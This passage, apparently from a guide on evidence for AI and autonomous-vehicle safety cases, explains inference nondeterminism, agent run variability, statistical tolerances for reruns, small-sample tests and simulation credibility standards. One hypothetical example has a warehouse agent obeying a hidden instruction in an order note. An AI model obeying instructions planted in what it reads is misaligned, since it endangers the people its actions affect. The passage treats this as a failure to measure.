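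A fixed seed has the same weakness. If the random number falls close to the boundary between two tokens, a tiny shift in their probabilities changes which one the engine draws. Yuan and colleagues add that a different order of computation can alter the sequence of random numbers.

### How other people's requests affect the answer

Thinking Machines Lab disputes a common explanation for why a language model's answers vary from run to run. According to that explanation, a graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among its cores, which finish in an unpredictable order. But if a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, the results are identical to the last bit.

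The article attributes the variation to batch size instead. A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. The kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, may split their sums differently for small and large batches to keep all the cores busy. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same request can get different answers at different times. The server would repeat its answers exactly if every user sent the same requests again, but no single user can arrange that.

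Researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

Their remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest operation to convert was attention, in which the model draws on earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel splits a sum into as many parts as are needed to keep the cores busy, so a sum over 1,000 tokens might be split into four parts of 250. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the parts, for example at 256, with the last part holding the remaining 232, so the order of additions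 doesn't depend on how busy the server is. With these kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

Making the server deterministic slowed it down. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, the standard version of vLLM, a widely used inference engine, took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard version. Thinking Machines Lab had done little to optimise the kernels, so later versions may be faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another engine, SGLang, built on this work.

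Batch-invariant kernels do not make results identical across different GPUs or software versions, and an evaluator who tests a hosted model cannot install them on the vendor's servers.

### Hardware and numerical precision

In a paper that later appeared as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues measured how much these differences in hardware affect benchmark scores. They ran four small open-weight models at temperature 0 in twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They repeated this in three numerical formats. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, while BF16 and FP16 use 16. BF16, the more common of the two 16-bit formats, keeps fewer significant digits than FP16.

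The table gives the standard deviation of the score across the twelve set-ups, in percentage points, for two of the models. The first model reasons at length before it answers, and the second doesn't.

| Model and benchmark | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 (30 problems) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 (500 problems) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
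| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

The 9-point figure highlighted in the paper's abstract is less alarming than it looks because AIME'24 has only 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the standard deviation amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. However, over 90% of the reasoning model's MATH500 answers differed somewhere between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The text can therefore change a lot even when the score is stable, which matters if the claim concerns what the model writes before its answer.

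FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between set-ups. But if the deployed system runs in BF16, a test in FP32 measures a slightly different system.

Averaging over several attempts is an alternative to higher precision. When the reasoning model sampled its AIME'24 answers at a temperature above 0, the standard deviation between set-ups in BF16 fell from 1.7 points with 16 attempts per problem to 0.4 with 64. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging when there is enough computing time, and FP32 when using a single run at temperature 0. The largest models they tested had about 8 billion parameters, so their numbers may not apply to frontier models.

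The two 2025 studies disagree about the cause. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation as an example of an incomplete one. The results from the twelve set-ups can't settle the disagreement, because a change of GPU or batch size could alter the order under either explanation. Both explanations are reasons to record the hardware and batch settings and not to assume that temperature 0 removes the variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that updates to drivers and software libraries can also change the arithmetic.

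### How small differences grow in long agent runs

An agent's early choices affect what it sees later, so one different word can lead to a different outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of an agent at temperature 0 on the same programming task. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted its new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

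Such splits happen early. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, half of all pairs of runs had diverged by the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and by the 56th at temperature 0, both within the first 1% of a typical run. The later divergence at temperature 0 did not make the scores more stable. Their standard deviation did not fall for any of the six combinations of model and scaffold, and it rose for some.

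Temperature 0 can also lower the score. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks on average at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. A developer who chose temperature 0 for reproducibility could therefore underestimate a dangerous capability.

Tools and environments add variation of their own, for example when a web page loads slowly, and so do simulators that don't repeat exactly.

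In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently agents succeed or fail. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with five runs per task and the temperature set to 0 where the provider allowed it. For each task they took the share of successful runs, *p*, computed (2*p* − 1)², and averaged the result over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed.

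By this measure, consistency was low for every model, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Agents tended to use the same types of action in each run but in a different order.

With only five runs per task, the measure overstates the consistency of inconsistent agents. An agent with exactly a 50% chance of success on every task would have a true consistency of 0, but its average score over five runs would be 0.2. The published paper corrects an error in the outcome consistency calculation from an earlier preprint, so anyone quoting these scores should check which version they come from.

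Consistency matters because two agents with the same average score can pose different problems. In a *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton, including Rabanser, point out that an operator can take precautions if an agent always fails on the same identifiable tasks, but not if it fails on different ones each time. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the NIST draft treats the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

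Reporting only the best run hides how reliably a model reaches that score. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office software tasks, the best runs of Claude Opus and Qwen both scored 0.80, but Qwen did not reach that score reliably in its three runs.

### Deriving a tolerance for a rerun

Once a team has measured the variation, it can calculate how far apart two honestly reported results may be. For example, the warehouse model answered 355 of the 500 questions on the public logistics benchmark correctly, or 71%. Suppose it always gets 305 questions right and 95 wrong, and answers each of the other 100 correctly half the time.

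1. Find the average within-item variance. If a model passes an item with probability *p*, the variance of one attempt is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0 for the 400 questions with a certain outcome and 0.25 for the other 100, so the average is 100 × 0.25 / 500 = 0.05.
2. Divide by the number of items and take the square root to get the standard error of a run's score: √(0.05 / 500) = 0.01, or 1 point.
3. Multiply by √2, because both runs vary, and by 1.96, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The limit is 1.96 × √2 × 1 = 2.8 points.

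A real team doesn't know these probabilities, but it can estimate the average variance by giving the model each question twice. The estimate is half the share of questions on which the two attempts disagree. In this example, the attempts would disagree on about 50 of the 500 questions, or 10%, so the estimate is again 0.05.

Many evaluators skip this step and calculate the standard error from the overall score, as √(0.71 × 0.29 / 500), or 2.0 points. This gives a limit of 5.6 points, twice as large as it should be for a rerun of the same questions, because the formula treats all 500 questions as equally uncertain, although the model's answers to 400 of them never change.

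The limit of 2.8 points applies when the same team repeats the measurement. A different team will have different hardware and software, and perhaps different undocumented practices, which shift the whole score up or down. If these shifts have a standard deviation of 3 points and are independent of the run-to-run variation, the variances add. The standard deviation of one team's result is then √(1² + 3²) = 3.16 points, and the limit for two teams is 1.96 × √2 × 3.16 = 8.8 points. ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, uses the same approach. In its terms, 2.8 points is the repeatability limit and 8.8 points is the reproducibility limit.

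More attempts per question would barely lower the limit for two teams. With five attempts, the limit for a repeat falls from 2.8 points to 1.2, but the limit for two teams falls only from 8.8 to 8.4, because extra attempts don't reduce the differences between set-ups. To lower that limit further, the teams have to find out what differs between their set-ups and standardise it.

The figure of 3 points is invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. If a team calculates a standard deviation of 3 points from only three set-ups, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 1.6 to 19 points, even if the shifts follow a normal distribution. Until more laboratories have run the same evaluation, a reproducibility limit is a rough guess, and the safety case should state how many set-ups the limit is based on.

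Replications usually use new test items too, so they need a wider limit. A second team that writes its own 500 questions may happen to write more easy ones. A first attempt at a randomly chosen question has the full variance of 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.21, of which 0.05 comes from the model's inconsistency and 0.16 from differences between questions. The formula that was too lenient for a rerun on the same questions is therefore correct for new ones.

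| What differs between the two results | Standard deviation of one result, in points | 95% limit, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| The questions | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| The set-up | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| The set-up and the questions | 3.6 | 10.0 |

The limits of 5.6 and 10.0 points assume that the second team draws its new questions from the same population, which nobody can guarantee if the team writes its own. They also assume that the questions are statistically independent. If a team makes ten versions of each of 50 basic questions, its sample may behave more like 50 questions than 500.

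A result within the limit doesn't prove that nothing has changed. If an update lowered the model's true score by 2.8 points, a repeat would still fall within the limit about half the time. About one in twenty repeats will fall outside the limit even when nothing has changed. If the limit is wide, two teams' scores can differ by 8 points and still count as agreeing, but the teams will have learned little about the true value.

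To detect a difference of *d* between two versions, a team needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*² runs of each, where *s* is the standard deviation of a single run and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points for their coding agents. With that standard deviation, a team needs 9 runs of each agent to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 to detect 1 point.

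### What mixed models add

The calculation above handles one model at a time and treats the questions as interchangeable. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) recommends a more efficient method, generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but not in AI evaluation. This is the report that separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general.

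In a simple model of this kind, the probability *p* that a system answers a question correctly depends on the system's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

A system with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The model is "mixed" because it treats each system's ability as a fixed unknown and the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions. Evaluators fit it to all the systems' answers at once, so every system's results help them estimate how hard each question is.

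Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, shows that on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of general accuracy were similar to those from simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed set of questions but not on the wider population of questions. A buyer can't tell from this benchmark which model in such a pair is better at science in general.

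Mixed models also separate inconsistency on individual questions from differences between questions. The summary compares two sets of reasoning tasks, on both of which the AI models averaged about 83%. On "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, the AI models were fairly consistent on each question but found some questions much harder than others. On "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid, they were less consistent on each question, and the questions differed less in difficulty. A repeat of Formal Fallacies therefore needs a wider tolerance than a repeat of Penguins in a Table, and would gain more from extra attempts.

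The estimated difficulties can also help find faulty questions. If nearly every model fails a question that its writer labelled easy, someone should check the answer key.

A mixed model requires more assumptions than a simple average, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties. If these assumptions fail, the model can give narrow intervals around a wrong answer. Keller and colleagues argue that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data. For a safety case, it seems sensible to report the simple average as well and to explain any large difference between the two estimates.

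### Small samples and rare failures

The normal approximation behind these limits is inaccurate when there are few runs or few failures. For example, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only 10 attempts at "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI reported that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of them. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a snapshot from later in the model's development), which completed it in 6 of 10.

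The rate doubled, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance. Fisher's exact test assumes that both checkpoints are equally capable, so the 9 successes are spread at random over the 20 attempts. There are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 attempts succeed. The first checkpoint gets 3 or fewer successes in 31,060 of them, and the second does in another 31,060. Two equally capable checkpoints with 9 successes between them would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.37).

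This doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally capable either. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is roughly 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes in 10 attempts, compared with the older one's 3, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

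AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. That strengthens the case, but on its own, even a comparison with 0 successes in 10 attempts would give a *p* as high as 0.21. Comparing the average number of steps completed per attempt might be more informative than comparing completions, because it would also use information from the failed attempts. The older checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps.

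Some claims do not need the comparison. One genuine success refutes the claim that a model cannot complete such an attack, and both checkpoints had at least three.

A test with no failures still leaves uncertainty about the failure rate. Suppose the warehouse team improves its agent and then sees no failures in 300 independent orders. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in the 300 orders would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

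The upper bound assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs consist of 30 order notes with ten attempts each, and the agent treats each note the same way every time, the team in effect has only 30 observations, and the upper bound is about 9.5%. The bound also applies only to orders like those in the test, so it doesn't cover a better-worded instruction that nobody has tried.

The warehouse team had 3 failures in May and 6 in June, with 500 orders each time. Fisher's exact test gives a *p* of about 0.5, so the increase is no reason to suspect a change. The difference would have been significant at the 5% level only with at least 12 failures in June. If the team considers a fourfold increase too dangerous to miss, it has to run more orders. A narrower tolerance would mostly produce false alarms.

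### Identical outputs or matching distributions?

A bit-identical rerun reproduces every token exactly, which helps with debugging because any difference must have a cause other than chance. The compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025 was hard to find partly because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Thinking Machines Lab argues more broadly that engineers who get used to small numerical differences can dismiss real bugs as noise.

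Exact reruns also help investigate accidents. If a cart enters an occupied aisle, investigators could replay the agent's decision, remove one sentence from the order note and see whether the decision changes. Without exact replay, they would have to run each version many times to separate the sentence's effect from chance. Comparing token probabilities can make these checks more sensitive, because the probabilities may shift even when the text does not. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) uses this comparison to study nondeterminism in more detail.

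Most claims in a safety case, however, are about how often something happens, and identical outputs are poor evidence for such claims. Suppose two tokens are almost tied when the agent reads one order note, and on an ordinary server it obeys the hidden instruction 8 times in 1,000. On a deterministic server at temperature 0, it will obey either every time or never. If it never does, a team could run the note 1,000 times and report no failures, but every run would repeat the same observation. The deployed agent shares its server with other requests, so it would still fail on that note 0.8% of the time.

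To support a claim about frequency, a rerun has to reproduce the distribution of outcomes within the tolerance. The team should compare results for individual items or groups of items as well as the total. If the agent reopened the aisle on 3 quiet night-time orders in May and on 3 rush-hour orders in June, its failure rate would be the same, but the June failures would put people in more danger.

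*Stochastic CHAOS* goes further and opposes deterministic inference altogether, but a team can measure how an agent's behaviour varies and still be able, in principle, to replay any attempt exactly. To do both, it can run the agent at the temperature it will use in deployment, with batch-invariant kernels and a different recorded seed for each attempt. Exact replay also requires control of the server, unchanged hardware and software, and tools that return the same results each time. With a hosted model, the team has to rely on stored transcripts and on enough repeated runs to estimate the variation.

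## Evidence from simulations

The warehouse operator bases its claim that carts stay out of occupied aisles on 10,000 simulated shifts. Running that many shifts with real staff to count the failures would be unsafe. Simulation also lets engineers test rare events as often as they need, for example by having a pedestrian step into the road on every run. But the simulated world is a model, and a mistake in it can make a dangerous system look safe.

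Regulators' most detailed rules on simulated evidence cover automated driving. Suppose the warehouse operator also wants a driverless shuttle to carry staff from the car park, and the shuttle's developer tests it mostly in simulation.

### What a simulation adds to the record

A simulated run needs an ordinary run record plus a description of the artificial world.

| Item | Shuttle example | Why it matters |
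|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 12 m ahead | "Pedestrian crossing" could mean thousands of different situations |
| Simulator version | Release 4.2, with the versions of its maps and 3D objects | An update can change how vehicles move |
| Physics model | Tyre friction 0.7, mass 2,900 kg | Affects the braking distance |
| Sensor models | Camera noise, laser reflections lost in rain | Determine what the driving software can detect |
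| Random seeds | Separate seeds for traffic, weather and sensor noise | Fixing one seed may leave the others free to vary |
| Time step | 0.05 seconds | Affects the accuracy of the physics |
| Interface to the system under test | The simulator waits for the software, then adds a delay of 0.2 seconds | Affects how fast the shuttle seems to react |

The time step is the interval at which the simulator updates positions. At 30 km/h the shuttle moves 42 cm in 0.05 seconds, so a simulator that checks for contact only at each step could miss a glancing blow. Some game engines also vary the step depending on how fast the computer draws each frame, so the same scenario can turn out differently on a busy computer.

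The interface between the simulator and the driving software is easy to overlook. In synchronous mode, the simulator stops its clock until the driving software responds. This makes runs more repeatable, but software that needs a full second to decide appears to react instantly. If the real shuttle takes 0.2 seconds to decide, it travels another 1.7 m at 30 km/h before it starts to brake, so the team has to add that delay to the simulation.

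The record should also include how much of the real vehicle was used in each test. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, distinguishes software-in-the-loop tests on ordinary computers, hardware-in-the-loop tests with the final components, and vehicle-in-the-loop tests with a real vehicle in a partly virtual setting. It also separates closed-loop tests, in which simulated traffic responds to the vehicle, from open-loop tests, in which it does not.

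### Repeatable, correct and realistic

A simulator can repeat itself exactly and still be wrong, either because its code has a bug or because its equations don't fit the real world. A vehicle that brakes with constant force needs a distance of

*v*² / (2*μg*)

to stop, where *v* is its speed, *μ* the friction between tyres and road, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 km/h with friction of 0.7, that is 5.1 m. If a programmer leaves out the 2, the simulator gives 10.1 m every time. Rerunning it will never expose the mistake, but comparing its output with the formula will.

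Suppose the code is right but the road is wet, and the real friction coefficient is 0.4. The real shuttle needs 8.8 m to stop, but the simulator still gives 5.1 m. Only measurements on a wet road would reveal the error.

Verification checks a simulator's code against its equations, and validation compares its results with reality. Validation always applies to a particular use. A simulator with crude graphics may predict braking distances well but be useless for testing whether a camera can detect someone in dark clothing.

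### What the standards require

The European Commission's rules cover all three properties. For repeatability, the manufacturer must measure the variance of any model with random elements and be able to rerun it deterministically. As with language models, testers need the variance to support claims about how often an outcome occurs, and the exact rerun for debugging.

The manufacturer must document how it checked the code for correctness, such as by comparing results with exact solutions where these exist. It must search the input parameters widely enough to find combinations that make the simulator unstable or unrealistic. It must also estimate numerical errors, including those from rounding and the time step, and keep them too small to affect validation.

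To assess how realistic the simulation is, the manufacturer chooses the measures, scenarios and thresholds for comparing it with the real world, and justifies the tolerance given the purpose of the test. It then works out how uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure affects the results, and adds safety margins to account for it. This defines an "envelope" within which the simulation can support the safety assessment.

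For traceability, the manufacturer must also store every version of the toolchain (the combination of simulation tools) that produced data for certification, trace each output to its set-up, and collect the documentation in a simulation handbook. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) gives guidance for one chapter of such a handbook and anticipates similar documents for the rest of the toolchain.

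These rules set no numerical threshold for how closely a simulation must match reality, so much depends on whether the approval authority questions the manufacturer's choice of threshold. The authority may carry out its own physical tests. The rules also require the validation scenarios to be sufficient to ensure that the toolchain performs the same way in scenarios outside the validation scope, which no finite set of tests can guarantee.

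NASA's approach came out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The current edition of its *Standard for Models and Simulations*, NASA-STD-7009B (2024), has 43 mandatory requirements, according to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*. Teams rate a simulation's credibility from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. For validation, a 4 means that all the simulation's outputs compare favourably with data from the real system. ESRD's *Trustworthiness in Simulation* explains that teams report separate ratings for the simulation's capability and its results.

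A report can comply with a documentation standard and still describe a poor simulation. NASA notes that six requirements in the original edition of its standard only oblige a team to document what it did, and to say so clearly if it did nothing. This disclosure is still useful, because a reader who finds "no validation" in a report knows to discount the result.

ASME V&V 40, first published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in 2018, is a standard for computer models of medical devices. A team first states the question that the model will help answer and the model's exact role, called its context of use. The required rigour then depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A model that supplements animal tests and clinical data needs less evidence than one that replaces them.

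| | EU automated-driving rules | NASA-STD-7009B | ASME V&V 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the simulator repeat itself? | Measure the variance and allow exact reruns | Report it with the uncertainty of the results | Covered indirectly, under software quality and numerical error |
| Is the code correct? | Check code and calculations | Rate verification from 0 to 4 | Check code and calculations, with rigour that depends on risk |
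| Does it match reality well enough? | Compare with real data within a justified tolerance, and define an envelope | Rate validation from 0 to 4 | Compare with real data, and judge how relevant the comparison is to the context of use |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the EU rules to add requirements for automated valet parking but did not change those on simulation credibility.

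Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a framework for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. The first of the framework's two parts, provisionally UN Regulation No. 185, was still a draft in early October. In a notification dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. The regulation will take effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object.

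The second part is a Global Technical Regulation, which does not bind drivers or manufacturers directly. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains that each signatory is expected to start incorporating all or part of the regulation into national law, and gives notice if it cannot.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after launch than on fixed pass/fail tests. This makes the quality of the manufacturer's own simulations very important. Under a June proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each toolchain. An existing UN regulation on driver assistance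 already has an annex on simulation credibility. But GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues in separate talks about letting simulations replace physical tests more widely.

### How much confidence a test tool needs

A simulator is also software, and two older standards help engineers decide how much to trust the software they use. Their reasoning applies to language models, though neither standard was written for them.

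ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, bases the tool confidence level (TCL) on what could happen if a tool malfunctions and whether anything else would catch the error.

| Could the tool introduce a safety-relevant error or fail to detect one? | Confidence that other measures would prevent or catch the tool's mistake | Level |
|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
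| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 |

Qualification is formal evidence that a tool is fit for its use, and a tool at TCL1 does not need it. At the higher levels, a team can qualify the tool by, for example, testing it against its requirements or assessing the supplier's development process. The shuttle's simulator could fail to detect an error, because a bug in it might hide a collision. If engineers repeat every critical scenario on a track, they may have high confidence of catching the bug. If simulation is their only evidence, the simulator belongs at TCL3.

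Aviation engineers use DO-330 with the software standard DO-178C to assign tools one of five qualification levels, with level 1 the strictest. For the most critical flight software, a tool whose output becomes part of that software needs level 1. A test tool that could only fail to detect an error needs level 5, or the stricter level 4 if the team uses its results to justify dropping other checks.

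The same distinction is useful for an AI test harness. A judge model that helps people choose which transcripts to read can make mistakes without much harm, since people still read some of the others. If the team stops reading transcripts because the judge flagged nothing, it needs much stronger evidence that the judge is reliable.

The European Commission derived a criticality step from ISO 26262 to decide whether a model or tool needs a full credibility assessment. The assessor considers how badly people could be hurt if the simulation is wrong and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. The full assessment is then required, left to the assessor's discretion, or not required. Tool qualification mostly concerns malfunctions, so a qualified simulator can still use the wrong friction value for a wet road.

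### When the same scenario gives different results

Many driving simulators are built on game engines, whose designers prioritize smooth play over exact repeatability. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues measured the effect on repeatability in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021). They set up six scenarios at a T-junction, with vehicles and pedestrians following fixed waypoints, and ran each 1,000 times. They also ran other software alongside the simulator to load the computer's processors by up to 95%.

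The researchers recorded the position of each vehicle and pedestrian every 0.1 seconds of simulated time. They then calculated the standard deviation of each position across the repeated runs and reported the largest. They set the tolerance at 1 cm because a tolerance of 1 m could not separate a collision from a near miss, and a very small one would flag harmless rounding differences.

| Scenario | Largest deviation under any conditions | Largest deviation at up to 75% load, before any collision |
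|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, one vehicle hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Almost 0 |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The 59 cm is a standard deviation, so individual runs may have deviated by more. This variation occurred even though the simulator ran in synchronous mode with a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds. In preliminary work, none of the game engine's settings for greater determinism had helped much either, so using such a setting doesn't prove that a simulator's results are repeatable.

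Chance and colleagues attribute much of the variation to collisions and heavy load. They argue that rounding alone doesn't explain it, because rounding errors repeat unless the order of operations changes, which can happen when several processor cores share the work. Route-finding software can also choose differently between equally good paths from one run to the next.

Problems like these can be rare enough for a small study to miss. In the preliminary work, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and the other three were off by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a team that ran the scenario 100 times would have a 74% chance of seeing no bad run.

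Chance and colleagues recommend ending a simulation when a collision occurs and keeping the computer's load at or below 75%. A simulation that ends there can support a claim about whether the shuttle hits anyone, but not about injuries or later collisions. The 75% figure comes from one computer and an old version of CARLA, so other teams need to find their own limit. The simulated vehicles followed fixed routes, and driving software that reacts to camera images might amplify small differences, much as a single word can change the rest of an agent's run.

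Software engineers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others when nothing has changed. Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on what counted as a failure. These figures are hard to compare because the scenarios and definitions differ. *SensoDat* (2024) notes that drone tests also vary, both between simulation and reality and within simulation.

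Flaky simulators can also distort the search for dangerous scenarios, and Amini and colleagues have studied their effect on driving tests. An automated search typically changes a scenario slightly, runs it, and keeps the change if the vehicle comes closer to a crash. If how close the vehicle comes varies by chance between runs, the search may keep a change that made no difference and discard one that would have exposed a fault.

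*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes one suggested remedy, which is to run each scenario in two simulators and put more trust in matching verdicts. This should reduce the effect of random differences, but it can't reveal a mistake that both simulators share, such as an optimistic value for friction.

### A worked example of mixed verdicts

Suppose that the shuttle's developer runs 200 scenarios 10 times each. The shuttle passes a run if it stops without touching anyone. It passes all ten runs in 180 scenarios and fails all ten in 8. The other 12 have mixed verdicts:

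| Failures in ten runs | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 |

If a scenario fails 3 times in 10, a single run misses the failure 70% of the time. If these shares are the true failure rates, running each of the 200 scenarios once would on average show a failure in only 4 or 5 of the 12 mixed scenarios. A second round of single runs would give a different result for about 4 of the 12, and the developer might spend a week looking for the cause of a difference that was due to chance.

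Ten runs can also be too few. The chance of seeing no failures in ten runs is only 3% if the failure rate is 30% (0.7^10), but about 35% if the rate is 10% (0.9^10). Some of the 180 clean scenarios may therefore be mixed ones in which the shuttle happened to pass all ten runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at a rate of 10%, the developer needs 29 runs per scenario. It makes sense to use the extra runs on scenarios that the shuttle passed narrowly.

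If the claim is that the shuttle never hits the pedestrian in these scenarios, all 12 count against it until somebody shows that the simulator is at fault. The 2022 test-selection study discarded cases like these as flaky when it built its dataset. That may be reasonable for training a tool that selects tests, but doing the same in a safety case would remove 46 recorded failures.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) separates randomness in the algorithms from variability in the machines that run the tests. The developer can look for the cause in three steps:

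1. Fix all the seeds and replay the steering and braking commands from a failed run. If the shuttle's path still changes, the simulator is varying.
2. Feed the recorded sensor data to the driving software several times. If its commands change, the software is varying.
3. If neither varies, run the complete scenario with different seeds. Any variation now comes from deliberate randomness, such as how fast the pedestrian walks.

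If a simulator fault caused the failure, the developer needs to fix the fault and rerun the simulation. A failure that appears only when the pedestrian walks quickly is a finding about the shuttle, and the developer should probably split the scenario into slow and fast versions.

### Matching simulated runs to track tests

Even if all 2,000 simulated runs could be reproduced exactly, the developer would still have to show that the simulated shuttle behaves like the real one. It therefore sends a dummy pedestrian across a test track five times in each of five conditions and measures the distance between the dummy and the stopped shuttle. Before the tests, it decides that the average simulated and real distances must agree to within 0.3 m.

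A matched simulation has to reproduce the track test as it happened, even where the test departed from the engineers' plan. If the dummy set off 0.1 seconds late, the simulated pedestrian has to as well. Each simulated run therefore takes its inputs, including the shuttle's speed, the dummy's path and the measured friction, from the log of one track test and is labelled with that test's identifier.

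| Condition | Average gap on the track | Average gap in simulation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h, dry | 4.1 m | 4.2 m | 0.1 m |
| 20 km/h, dry | 2.9 m | 3.1 m | 0.2 m |
| 30 km/h, dry | 1.4 m | 1.6 m | 0.2 m |
| 20 km/h, wet | 2.3 m | 2.5 m | 0.2 m |
| 30 km/h, wet | 0.4 m | 1.2 m | 0.8 m |

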